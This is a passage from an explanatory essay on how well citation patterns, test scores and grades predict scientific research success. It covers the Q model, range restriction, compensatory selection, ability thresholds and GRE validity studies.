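More worryingly, the near-zero correlations may be too low. Average citations per work were extremely skewed in all three groups, and skew shrinks a correlation. An average over three or four papers is also unreliable, which shrinks the correlation further. The tests also used citation totals, which one very famous paper can dominate, although Simonton's rule concerns the number of hits.

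Kwiek and Roszka's study of 144,314 Polish scientists seems to contradict equal odds. They found that the most productive tenth differed from the rest mainly in how much they published in the top tenth of journals, and little in how much they published in lower-ranked ones. However, their measure of productivity gives extra weight to papers in prestigious journals, which automatically creates part of that difference.

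The equal-odds rule compares different scientists, so it does not imply that one scientist could double her hits by doubling her output. If she doubled it by splitting each study into two thinner papers, her hit rate would probably fall.

### When the best paper comes

If every paper has the same chance of success, a scientist's best paper could come at any point in a career. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tested this in 2016 by putting each scientist's papers in order of publication and finding the one with the most citations in its first ten years. That paper was about equally likely to be the first, the last, or any in between.

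This fits the familiar observation that scientists do their best-known work fairly young. They tend to publish more papers in those years, which gives them more chances. A paper a scientist writes at sixty is as likely to become her best-known work as one she wrote at thirty.

The finding limits how much a hiring committee can learn from an early record. If a candidate has written ten of an eventual 50 papers, the chance that the best is among them is only one in five. But the finding comes from studying people with long careers. It leaves out researchers who had no early success and left science, and they might have shown a different pattern. An even spread across thousands of people could also hide some who reliably peak early and others who reliably peak late.

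### Separating a personal factor from luck

Random timing does not make every scientist equally likely to write an important paper. Sinatra and colleagues found that some scientists had far more highly cited papers than chance would give them, and proposed the Q model to explain it. In the notation of Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years is

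$$c_{10} = Q \times P$$

Q varies between scientists but stays fixed throughout each one's career. P is luck, drawn for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Both are lognormal. A paper's citations equal Q times P, so a scientist with a Q of 3 gets 30 citations when P is 10, while a colleague with a Q of 1 needs a P of 30 to get the same number.

*Author Impact* (2020) explains that an analyst can estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the average logarithm of P, and undoing the logarithm. Averaging cancels much of the luck only when there are many papers. Suppose log P has a standard deviation of 1 and log Q has one of 0.5. The reliability of the measurement of log Q is then 0.20 with one paper, 0.50 with four, and 0.83 with twenty. Under those assumptions, a student's first paper is very weak evidence of a stable personal factor,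 while a mid-career researcher's record is fairly good evidence. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fitted a version with output as a third lognormal variable and got results consistent with the original ones for scientists.

Simkin argues that differences in Q need not reflect talent, because reputation could produce the same pattern. He simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each and gave none of them any talent. Papers gained citations when authors copied references from one another, and authors were more likely to copy a reference if its author already had many citations. A tenth of all citations were self-citations. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations fell on papers at random, the chance of this would be about 0.2 per cent.

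Copying citations is common. Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced identical misprints through reference lists and estimated that authors copy about 80 per cent of their citations. A made-up reference in a publisher's template was cited 400 times. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves for pure luck. With the correct curve, the Q model still fits better than pure luck, but by much less.

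There are two good replies. First, citations do follow merit to some extent, as Simkin concedes. Twenty-seven per cent of the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are among the most cited 0.93 per cent of mathematicians. Second, reputations grow over a career. If reputation were the main cause, scientists' best papers would tend to come late, but they do not. Simkin's simulation could not test this because every simulated scientist published all their papers at the start.

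Q describes a stable difference in how many citations scientists' papers attract, which could reflect a famous laboratory, a fashionable field or skill at publicity as well as research skill. If a department uses Q to hire, some of that difference may not carry over when the scientist moves. Q is also calculated from published papers, so it can't be used to assess applicants who have none.

### Runs of high-impact work

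The Q model holds a scientist's personal factor constant for life. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) challenged this with evidence that a scientist's best papers tend to come closer together than they would if luck were independent from paper to paper. With independent luck, the second-best of 50 papers would be within five places of the best, in order of publication, only about a fifth of the time. The paper proposes that a scientist's expected impact rises for a limited period and then falls back. Most scientists have at least one such streak, and usually only one.

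Streaks are compatible with the random timing of the best paper because a streak can begin at any point in the sequence of papers. They are also compatible with lasting differences between scientists, because the streak model describes changes within one career, whereas the Q model was designed to compare scientists with one another.

A cluster of highly cited papers may be a single discovery counted several times. A scientist who finds something important will write follow-up papers on it, and readers who cite the first will often cite the others. Scientists did not publish more than usual during their streaks of highly cited work, which makes it less likely that they were splitting one result into extra papers, but the papers they did write could still all have drawn on the same idea.

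Either way, a department that hires a scientist in the middle of a streak is likely to be disappointed, because the recent papers overstate what the scientist will do over the next twenty years. The papers are also related to each other, so five of them are weaker evidence than five successes on unrelated problems.

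## Reading correlations from highly selected groups

A department can only learn how well its predictions worked for the applicants it admitted, most of whom had high test scores. The correlation between scores and later success in this group can be far lower than it would have been among everyone who applied. The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it ranks the people already selected. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, quote Burt and add that many studies still make this mistake.

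### How selection shrinks a correlation

Suppose a test correlates 0.40 with later research quality among applicants, both measures have a standard deviation of 1 in that group, and the department admits the top tenth by test score alone. Among those admitted, each extra point on the test still predicts 0.40 more points of quality on average. People with the same test score also differ in quality as much as they did among applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.917 (the square root of 1 − 0.40²).

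Removing everyone below the cutoff reduces the standard deviation of test scores to 0.411. Differences in test scores now account for a spread in quality of only 0.164 (0.40 × 0.411), while the total spread in quality is still 0.931. Dividing 0.164 by 0.931 gives a correlation of about 0.18.

The general formula for direct selection, in which only the predictor decides who gets in, is

$$r_{\text{restricted}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

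Here r is the correlation among applicants, and u is the selected group's standard deviation on the predictor divided by the applicants'. On a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 shrinks as follows:

| Group admitted by test score | u | Correlation within the group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Even if a department turns away only half of its applicants, the correlation is more than a third smaller among the students it admits than among all applicants. A smaller correlation is also harder to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result, a study needs about 47 people if the correlation is 0.40, but about 240 if it is 0.18. A department that admits ten students a year would take about 24 years to admit 240.

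People also select themselves into fields. *Utility of Predicting Group Membership and the Role of Spatial Visualization* (Humphreys, Lubinski and Yao, 1993) used data on about 400,000 American students who took a battery of tests in 1960. Those who later became engineers and physical scientists had scored high on spatial and mechanical reasoning. Universities hardly tested for either, so the students must have sorted themselves into those fields. Spatial ability could therefore look unimportant among working engineers even if no employer or university had selected for it.

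### Running the correction backwards

An evaluator who knows the correlation among admitted students can estimate the one among applicants by running the formula the other way:

$$r_{\text{applicants}} = \frac{r/u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2/u^2}}$$

In this version, r is the correlation in the selected group. Quantargo's *range.correction*, a documentation page for the statistical software R, gives the same formula and calls it by its usual name, Thorndike Case 2. With r = 0.177 and u = 0.411, the corrected correlation is 0.40. If the correlation in the selected group is zero, the corrected one is also zero, so range restriction can't explain the lack of a correlation under direct selection.

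The correction assumes that the same straight line fits the whole range of scores, and that outcomes are equally scattered around it at every score. The department cannot check either assumption among people it rejected, because it has no outcomes for them. If scores strongly predict outcomes up to the cutoff but not at all above it, the correction will extend the flat line below the cutoff and make the test wrongly appear useless for all applicants.

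The formula also assumes that the department selected on the test alone (Le and Schmidt, 2006), which few departments do. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants and admitted the top fifth on the sum of a test score and school grades. In one such data set, the test correlated 0.57 with success among applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. Over 1,000 repetitions, the direct-selection formula's estimate was too low by 0.10 on average, even after they had removed the overlap between test scores and grades, and by 0.14 when they admitted only a tenth. Three methods that allowed for selection on both predictors were off by 0.03 or less on average.

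These methods did well partly because the simulated data fitted their assumptions. Some evidence also comes from real people, in a study of learner drivers that Zimmermann and colleagues describe. People who failed the theory test still took the practical test, so the researchers could hide those people's results, estimate the full correlation from the rest, and compare the estimate with the true correlation. One of the three methods came close.

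Correcting a correlation for selection does not make a small study more informative. With 100 admitted students and an observed correlation of 0.18, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.36. After correction it runs from −0.05 to 0.68, so the test could be useless or extraordinarily good. Researchers in personnel selection also disagree about whether some published corrections are too large.

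### When applicants get in for different strengths

Most admissions committees let a strength in one part of an application make up for a weakness in another. A student who gets in with a poor test score probably had another strength, such as an excellent research record, while a student with a top score may have got in despite a thin record. Among those admitted, this compensatory selection can push a useful test's correlation with later performance to zero or below.

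A hypothetical department has 25 applicants, one for each combination of a test score from 1 to 5 and a research record from 1 to 5. In this example, the quality of each person's later research equals the test score plus twice the record. The department adds the test score to the record and admits the six people with a total of at least 8.

| Test score | Average quality, all applicants | Average record, those admitted | Average quality, those admitted |
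|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | none admitted | none admitted |
| 2 | 8 | none admitted | none admitted |
| 3 | 9 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.0 | 13 |

Among all 25 applicants, the test correlates 0.45 with quality. Among the six admitted, the correlation is zero. An extra point on the test still adds a point of quality, but among these six it comes, on average, with half a point less of research record, which cancels the gain. If the department counted the test double and admitted the six with the highest totals, the correlation would be −0.24. A department that relies too heavily on a test can therefore produce data in which higher scores seem to predict lower quality.

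*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) reports the same result from a larger simulation. An admissions test and research experience each correlated 0.50 with performance, and graduate schools admitted 23 per cent of the students. Even when the schools combined the two measures optimally, the test's correlation fell to 0.22 among admitted students. It was 0.02 in the less selective half of the schools, because students who were strong on both measures had gone to the more selective half. When the schools added the two scores but gave the test double weight, its correlation was 0.03 among all admitted students and −0.30 in the less selective half.

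Compensatory selection can hide a trait's importance even when the trait varies widely within the selected group. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) examines the 540 players in the 2018 National Basketball Association season. Their heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, but height had no significant correlation with points scored or with a broader measure of each player's contribution. Height still matters in basketball, but short players reach the league only if they are exceptional at nearly everything else.

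Huber and colleagues argue that a correlation of zero between test scores and performance among admitted students is evidence in a test's favour. If the test were worthless but committees still gave it weight, admitted students with high scores would tend to be weaker in other ways and would do worse. In their simulations, the correlation turned negative even when schools rejected only 5 per cent of applicants.

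This argument is clever, but real studies may not meet its conditions. Committees must have traded the test off against the rest of the application, and the rest must predict success. The study must be large enough to show that the correlation is close to zero, since a small study can easily miss a negative one. Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that selective universities often give students more money and better facilities. In a study that pools universities, that support could cancel out the negative correlation that a worthless test would otherwise show.

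### Testing for an ability threshold

A different explanation for low correlations in elite groups is that ability stops mattering once a person has enough of it. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, says people most often put the threshold at an IQ of 120, roughly the top 9 per cent of the population. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) list the psychologists Donald MacKinnon, Joseph Renzulli and Howard Gardner among those who have suggested a threshold.

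A low correlation cannot show whether there is a threshold, because direct range restriction would produce one anyway. The slope is more informative because range restriction leaves it unchanged, while a threshold would make it zero. But a small elite sample gives only a rough estimate of the slope. In the example with a correlation of 0.40, the slope among 100 people from the top tenth would have a standard error of about 0.22, making it hard to distinguish from zero. A good test of the threshold needs many more people and a measure on which very able people still get different scores.

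The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth was well placed to provide both. Julian Stanley started it at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 and planned to follow more than 5,000 people for 50 years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that researchers found four of the study's five cohorts by giving the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to children in seventh grade. An ordinary school test is too easy to distinguish between very able children. *Men and Women at Promise for Scientific Excellence* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2001) reports that a maths score of 390 put a child of that age in the top 1 per cent. The maximum was 800, which left more than 400 points to distinguish between children within that group.

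*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 of these people for more than 25 years. The higher their maths score by age 13, the more likely they were to have at least one patent or scientific publication as adults. This was true among people with the same highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so high scorers' better chances of getting a doctorate don't explain the whole pattern. Comparing people with the same degree probably understates the effect of ability, since those who earned a doctorate with a lower score may have had other strengths that made up for it.

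Other follow-ups found similar results for careers. *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007) tracked 2,409 people from the top 1 per cent. Their combined maths and verbal scores helped predict how much they accomplished, and the difference between the two scores predicted the field, such as whether a tenure-track post was in science or the humanities. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent before age 13 with 586 graduate students from top American science and engineering programmes. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful, for example in getting tenure-track posts at leading universities. A single early test had identified people who did as well as those graduate schools chose in their twenties from full applications.

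The top 1 per cent begins at an IQ of about 135, so these findings are strong evidence against a threshold at 120, at least for mathematical ability. Differences in outcome within that group could also be substantial. If ability correlated 0.40 with an outcome across the whole population, the expected outcome would be 0.56 standard deviations higher for a person at the one-in-ten-thousand level than for a person who just made the top 1 per cent. The correlation within the top 1 per cent would still be only 0.13.

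They are weaker evidence about which working scientists do the best research, because the counts of patents and publications partly measure who entered science, and one publication is a low standard. The study aimed to foster talent as well as find it, so some of the highest scorers may have received more opportunities.

A study of people already in research seems to point the other way. McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020), in *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest*, followed the fifth cohort, 714 doctoral students at top American programmes in 1992. Twenty-five years later, 152 of them were leaders by criteria such as a tenured post at a research university, 75 publications or 20 patents. The leaders' scores on the graduate admissions exam had not differed significantly from those of the rest of the cohort.

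But the exam was too easy for this group, whose average quantitative score was 742 out of 800. About 30 per cent of the men had the maximum. The programmes had also selected on these scores and on much else, and both kinds of selection probably weakened any remaining relationship. The result therefore neither supports nor rules out a threshold.

Working hours did separate the groups. In their mid-30s, male leaders worked 56.5 hours a week and other men 49.4, while female leaders worked 51.9 and other women 46.0. Graduate schools could not have selected students on how long they would work ten years later, so hours had more room to vary than test scores did. Some of the difference may also result from success, since junior professors at research universities have demanding jobs.

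### Roe's eminent scientists

The psychologist Anne Roe chose 64 scientists in their forties and fifties for the outstanding research they had already done, including the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger and the chemist Linus Pauling. According to the blog post *Roe's scientists* (2013), the group scored much higher than scientists or PhD holders in general on tests hard enough to challenge them.

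If ability stopped mattering above the level of a typical PhD, eminent scientists would not score much higher than other PhD holders, so the result is evidence against a threshold there. But Roe tested only 64 scientists, and their decades of research before the test may have improved their scores. Roe also included only successful scientists, so the study can't show how many equally high scorers had ordinary careers. Even if the average eminent scientist has a one-in-a-thousand test score, a person with that score may not have a good chance of becoming eminent.

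We also shouldn't expect the scores to rank Roe's scientists against one another, because choosing people for their success shrinks a correlation much as choosing them for their scores does. When Small simulated admitting everyone and then keeping only the top 1 per cent by performance, the test's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.20.

### Choosing within the selected group

A corrected correlation describes the applicants, so it is the right figure for an admissions committee but not for a laboratory that hires only from the students the committee admitted. Suppose again that the test correlates 0.40 with research quality. If the department admits the top tenth of applicants on the test, it raises average quality by 0.70 standard deviations. If a laboratory then hires the top tenth of those students on the same test, it gains only another 0.36, because their scores are already close together.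 It gains even less if many of them have the maximum score.

A test may still be useful to the laboratory even if its correlation with later quality is zero among admitted students. In the compensatory example, three of the six students had a research record of 5. Their test scores were 3, 4 and 5, and their later quality was 13, 14 and 15 respectively. Test scores alone would not help a supervisor choose among all six students, but a supervisor comparing students with equal records should hire the one with the highest score.

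## Using admissions tests and grades

Most of the evidence on whether admissions tests predict research ability comes from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American universities use to choose graduate students. The GRE dates from the 1940s and consists of the General Test, a test of general ability, and the Subject Tests, which cover what a student should have learned in an undergraduate degree in a field such as chemistry or psychology. In most of the studies below, the General Test had a verbal section (analogies, antonyms, sentence completion and reading comprehension), a quantitative section (mathematical problems and data interpretation) and an analytical section (reasoning problems). The publisher, Educational Testing Service (ETS), replaced the analytical section with a writing test in 2002.

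ETS's *test validity putting it in perspective* describes the GRE as a measure of readiness for graduate school and a predictor of first-year grades. ETS did not design either part of the test to identify good researchers. Schrader thought that, strictly speaking, a test should be judged only against its stated purpose. He added that high correlations with career success are unlikely because so many decisions and accidents come between admission and mid-career. But departments use the scores to choose future researchers.

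### What scores and grades predict

Kuncel and colleagues combined 1,753 independent samples totaling 82,659 graduate students. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the average correlation among enrolled students. The second is the operational validity, their estimate of the correlation among everyone who might apply.

| Outcome | GRE verbal | GRE quantitative | Subject Test | Undergraduate grades |
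|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First-year graduate grades | 0.24 → 0.34 | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.30 → 0.33 |
| Overall graduate grades | 0.23 → 0.34 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.31 → 0.41 | 0.28 → 0.30 |
| Comprehensive exams | 0.34 → 0.44 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23 → 0.42 | 0.25 → 0.47 | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.35 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
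| Research productivity | 0.07 → 0.09 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.21 | no data |
| Citations | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.24 | no data |

The GRE's analytical section predicted grades about as well as the other two sections, but its operational validity for finishing the degree was only 0.11. Kuncel, Wee and colleagues (2010), in *The validity of the Graduate Record Examination for master's and doctoral programs*, later pooled nearly 100 studies and found that GRE scores predicted grades and faculty ratings about as well for master's students as for doctoral students.

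The faculty ratings are the most encouraging result for a department that wants researchers, because they covered research ability, professional work, potential and overall performance, but not performance in class. The corrections also change this row the most. For the quantitative test, dividing the observed 0.25 by 0.72 to allow for disagreement between raters gives 0.35, and correcting for range restriction raises it to 0.47. The 0.72 is based on a reliability of 0.52. With the more recent estimate of 0.65, the 0.47 would fall to a little over 0.4.

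The range restriction correction depends on the choice of comparison group. Kuncel and colleagues compared students with everyone who took the GRE intending to study in the same broad area, and found that the students' quantitative scores varied only 73 per cent as much. But weaker students may not apply to a famous department because they assume it would reject them. Its applicants would then vary less than all test-takers do, so the department would gain less from the test than the corrected figures suggest.

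Undergraduate grades look worse in the table than they should. Kuncel and colleagues corrected the GRE figures for range restriction but not the grade figures, although departments select on grades too. In the uncorrected figures, which make a fairer comparison, undergraduate grades predicted graduate grades slightly better than either section of the General Test did.

The validities for research productivity and citations are much lower, for several reasons. Many graduate students in these samples probably never wanted research careers, and a reasoning test does little to predict who wants to publish. Kuncel and colleagues also had no reliability estimates for these outcomes, so they could not correct for noise in the counts. All of the citation data and most of the productivity data came from one study, published by Creager in 1966.

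How well admissions tests predicted finishing the degree varied greatly between settings. After allowing for chance and other statistical artefacts, the middle 90 per cent of estimated correlations between quantitative test scores and finishing ran from −0.13 to 0.53, so the average of 0.20 is a poor guide to how well the test would work in any particular department.

Combining predictors helps somewhat. General Test verbal and quantitative scores and undergraduate grades, weighted equally, correlated 0.53 with an average of graduate grades and faculty ratings. The Subject Test alone correlated 0.49 with the same average. Adding both General Test scores to the Subject Test raised the correlation only to 0.52, so a department that already has Subject Test scores learns little more from the General Test. Kuncel and colleagues did not include letters or research experience in these combinations,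 though most committees have both.

### Following test-takers into their careers

A few studies have followed GRE takers for a decade or more. Schrader describes one by Harmon of 355 fellowship candidates who took the tests in 1948. In 1959, Harmon collected ratings of their scientific achievement. Quantitative and Subject Test scores correlated 0.21 to 0.28 with the ratings, both in the whole group and among the 219 who won fellowships. Verbal scores had no significant correlation. Among the 136 who did not win, all the correlations were very low.

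It isn't clear why the scores didn't predict anything in that last group. Chance may partly explain it, since correlations in two groups of this size would often differ by 0.1 even if the tests worked equally well in both. Compensatory selection could also have contributed, because applicants who were refused despite high scores probably had weak applications otherwise. Or perhaps ability was easier to see in people who had the money to do research.

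Creager studied applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships, who were already a strong group. Across 2,306 of them, the quantitative test correlated 0.17 with citations and the Subject Tests 0.20, before any correction. Schrader's own sample of 150 psychologists gave higher figures than the 73 psychologists in Creager's data, but the order was the same:

| Test | Creager, 73 psychologists | Schrader, 150 psychologists |
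|---|---:|---:|
| GRE verbal | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| GRE quantitative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Subject Test | 0.33 | 0.41 |

With 150 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Schrader's correlation of 0.41 runs from about 0.27 to 0.54. The correlation is impressive for an exam these psychologists took before graduate school, about ten years or more before the citations appeared. They were also a selected group, since all had finished a doctorate and none worked only as clinicians outside universities.

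Psychologists with middling scores on the Subject Test were cited least. The 33 who scored 700 or more averaged 70 citations, the 78 who scored between 500 and 690 averaged 17, and the 39 who scored below 500 averaged 35. The low scorers may have had other strengths that got them into graduate school. With groups this small, a few heavily cited people could also have produced the pattern, but a weaker version of it remained when Schrader used a scale that reduced the influence of very large citation counts.

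High scores might lead to citations only because they get students into better departments. Schrader tested this by controlling for the rated quality of each psychologist's doctoral department. The Subject Test's correlation with citations fell from 0.41 to 0.34, and the verbal test's fell from 0.27 to 0.18. Better departments explain part of the link, but most of the Subject Test's correlation remained.

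Other follow-ups were less favourable. Schrader cites a 1971 study in which GRE scores did not predict psychologists' productivity and a 1978 study that found little relationship between the two. Judging by all the long follow-ups, the Subject Tests and the quantitative test probably predict later research to some extent, but these studies are old and cover few fields.

### Newer studies of doctoral students

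In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) collected data on 683 students who entered Vanderbilt University's biomedical doctoral programme between 2003 and 2011, and analysed the 495 with complete admissions records. GRE verbal and quantitative scores helped predict first-semester grades. But no GRE score predicted who would pass the qualifying exam, finish the doctorate, finish quickly, give more conference presentations, publish more first-author papers or win an individual grant.

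The near-zero correlation with publications is uncertain because only 271 students had publication data, which gives a margin of error of about 0.12 in either direction. Kuncel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.08 for research productivity, which lies within that margin, so the two studies do not conflict.

The result for finishing the doctorate is harder to dismiss. According to the study's confidence interval, a student whose quantitative score was one standard deviation higher was at most 3 percentage points more likely to finish. The average correlation of 0.14 in the older studies would imply a difference of about 7 points. However, the analysis counted the 17 per cent of students still enrolled as not having finished, which may have hidden a small effect.

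Selection may have hidden a larger correlation. Applicants with low GRE scores had to excel elsewhere in their applications to have a chance at Vanderbilt. Such compensatory selection can reduce a useful test's correlation to zero. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues controlled for undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college, but not for letters or personal statements. They acknowledge that their results cover only students who enrolled, whose verbal and quantitative scores were each about 100 points above the national average.

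Mentors also rated 210 of the graduates. Those with higher verbal scores got better ratings for handling classwork, keeping up with the literature and writing. Neither GRE scores nor undergraduate grades predicted ratings for experimental design or overall productivity as a scientist. Given the selection, this is modest evidence that the General Test measures abilities closer to those needed for coursework than for laboratory research.

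The dispute over admissions criteria is sharper in physics. In *Typical Physics PhD Admissions Criteria Limit Access to Underrepresented Groups*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) studied about one in eight of the students who entered American physics doctorates from 2000 to 2010. Equity in Graduate Education's *Virtual Journal Club* gives the sample as nearly 4,000 students in 27 programmes. The researchers concluded that GRE scores and undergraduate grades do not predict who finishes the doctorate.

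Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, argues that this conclusion comes from errors in the analysis. The model included the quantitative test and the physics Subject Test as separate predictors, although scores on the two correlated 0.55. Weissman compares this to predicting height from left and right shoe sizes. Each size adds almost no information once the other is in the model, so a careless analyst might throw out both.

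When Weissman combined the two test scores, the effect was about 4.5 times its standard error, far beyond the usual threshold for significance. American students at the 90th percentile on the combined score had about twice the odds of finishing as those at the 10th, or roughly a 75 per cent chance compared with 60 per cent. Undergraduate grades had a slightly smaller effect. Expressed as a correlation, the combined score's effect is about 0.13, almost the same as the uncorrected 0.14 from the older studies.

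Weissman also objects that the study compared students within prestige tiers of programmes. Admissions committees had sorted students into those tiers using test scores, recommendation letters and research experience. A student with low scores in a top-tier programme probably had unusually good letters, so comparing students within tiers introduces compensatory selection. Controlling for tier would be right if prestigious programmes were easier to finish. Weissman thinks the data suggest the opposite, but concedes that they can't settle the question.

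In their published response, Miller and colleagues compared students within individual programmes and used the physics test without the quantitative test. The physics test then just missed significance (p = 0.06). According to Weissman, they did not report a result for the combined score or for a model without programme rank. Weissman worked only from published tables, so his estimates are approximate. But his objection to separating two overlapping tests is convincing, and the study does not show that GRE scores fail to predict completion in physics.

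The contrast between physics and biomedicine may be real. When Kuncel and colleagues separated their results by discipline, the quantitative test's operational validity for finishing a degree was 0.31 in mathematics and the physical sciences but −0.09 in the life sciences. The verbal test's validities were 0.26 and 0.03, respectively. The life-science figures came from six samples with 1,055 students, so they are not very precise, but they agree with the Vanderbilt result.

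### Why knowledge of the field predicts better

Subject Tests had the highest validity for every outcome in the first table, which fits the pattern that *Do grades and tests predict adult accomplishment?* found across many occupations.

Kuncel and colleagues explain this with a pattern psychologists had already found in ordinary jobs. General ability helps people acquire knowledge, which then helps them do the work. A Subject Test measures that knowledge, so it should predict better than a test of general ability. A student who already knows a lot of chemistry can also learn new chemistry faster.

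A Subject Test may also partly measure interest. Someone who has read about psychology for pleasure since age eighteen will know more of it and be more likely to finish the doctorate. Kuncel and colleagues point out that the Subject Tests' advantage was especially large for finishing the degree, at 0.39 against 0.20 or less for the General Test. Motivation seems to matter more for finishing than for grades.

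But the gap may come from comparing different students. The Subject Test figure came from 2,575 students in 11 samples, while the verbal and quantitative figures came from 6,304 students in 32 samples. The social sciences are the only area with a separate Subject Test figure for finishing a degree, and there the Subject Tests had a validity of 0.30 and the quantitative test 0.31. That removes much of the evidence that interest explains the gap, although interest could still matter.

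A knowledge test also has an advantage in predicting comprehensive exams and graduate grades, because the exams are themselves tests of knowledge and the grades partly are. This can't fully explain the Subject Tests' results, since they also did best for research productivity. But their lead was small for faculty ratings (0.50 against 0.47) and citations (0.24 against 0.23), the two outcomes that come closest to measuring the quality of research.

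Differences in reliability don't explain the gap between the Subject Tests and the General Test, because the Subject Tests are slightly less reliable. Selection explains a little of the gap in the uncorrected figures, because it narrowed the spread of Subject Test scores less than that of General Test scores.

Knowing the subject probably does give students a head start, which should matter most early on, when they are still learning the basics of the field. Apart from Schrader's study of psychologists, there is less evidence that it makes anyone better at research ten years later. A Subject Test is also unfair to a good applicant from another field, such as a mathematician who wants to move into biology. Kuncel and colleagues recommend the General Test for such applicants, because it should predict how well they will learn the new subject.

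### The dispute over dropping the GRE

People who want to drop the GRE say that it keeps out able students for little benefit. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues report that in 2009–2010 White test-takers scored 18 to 32 per cent higher than Black test-takers, depending on the section. Students from poorer families also do worse on standardised tests, and some cannot afford the $195 fee to retake the exam. ETS, which runs the GRE, advises against cutoff scores partly because they exclude more applicants from these groups before a programme considers the rest of their applications.

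Critics can also cite studies that found no link between test scores and research or completion. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* lists several, including *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, in which scores did not predict how long 1,805 students took to finish or who left in the first year. These studies vary greatly in strength. Another on the list had 28 students, and a study that small would usually miss a correlation below about 0.37.

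Supporters reply that such studies look only at students who have already been selected. A defence of admissions tests in Skeptic magazine includes this criticism of the Vanderbilt study and others. Weissman cites a 1993 test of this argument in a psychology programme that did not use GRE scores for admission. The scores correlated 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses on statistics, assessment and research methods, but the correlations were much lower in a subset of these students with a narrower range of scores. This is good evidence that selection can hide a strong relationship, but it covers only coursework in one programme.

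Supporters also argue that without test scores, committees will put more weight on the rest of the file, and that this may be no fairer. Grades mean different things at different universities, and they have been rising. Fuse, Rath and colleagues (2026), who are critics of the GRE, cite evidence in *Undergraduate GPA does not predict success in PhD programs* that grade inflation has been greater at selective private colleges. A test that everyone takes can help an unknown student from a little-known college. Letters may also carry useful information, and they predicted publications in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, but it is easier to get one from a well-known professor if you attend that professor's university.

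A department that cares mainly about research would probably lose little by dropping the General Test. The quantitative test has an operational validity of 0.11 for research productivity, so choosing the top tenth of applicants on that test alone would raise average productivity by about 0.19 standard deviations. The Subject Test, with a validity of 0.21, would raise it by about 0.37. The actual loss would be smaller because committees already have grades, letters and research experience, which overlap with the scores. It could be larger if unreliable publication counts have made the tests look less predictive than they are. A department that wants students to pass difficult courses would lose more by dropping the test.

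None of these studies directly measured how much the scores add to the rest of the application among all applicants, which is what matters for the decision. Weissman suggested randomly assigning volunteer physics departments to use or ignore GRE scores for a year, then switching them, and following both sets of students. Miller and colleagues objected that using volunteers would bias the result and that the money would be better spent on changing admissions. Using volunteers would limit how widely the findings apply, but random assignment would still make the comparison among those departments fair.

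Graduate schools have mostly not waited for such a trial. In the 1990s, 93 per cent of psychology doctoral programmes required GRE scores. By early 2026, according to Fuse and colleagues, many major research universities had stopped requiring the General Test for doctoral applications. In October 2026, SC State, a public university in South Carolina, waived its GRE requirement for students starting in spring 2027 (SC State, 2026). Undergraduate admissions are moving the other way. The EDU Ledger's *Why Top Colleges Are Reversing Course on Test-Optional Admissions* (2026) reports that elite universities are bringing back tests. Notre Dame is one example (Notre Dame News, *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants*). Those decisions concern the SAT and ACT, which predict performance in undergraduate courses, so they are not evidence about choosing researchers.

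Many programmes that dropped the GRE still reject applicants whose undergraduate grade average is below 3.0 out of 4, though the evidence that grades predict research ability is no better than the evidence that tests do. At Vanderbilt, students whose undergraduate grades were one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to finish the doctorate, but grades did not predict publications. In physics, *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021) found that undergraduate grades predicted completion only indirectly, because students with better undergraduate grades tended to get better graduate grades, which in turn predicted completion.

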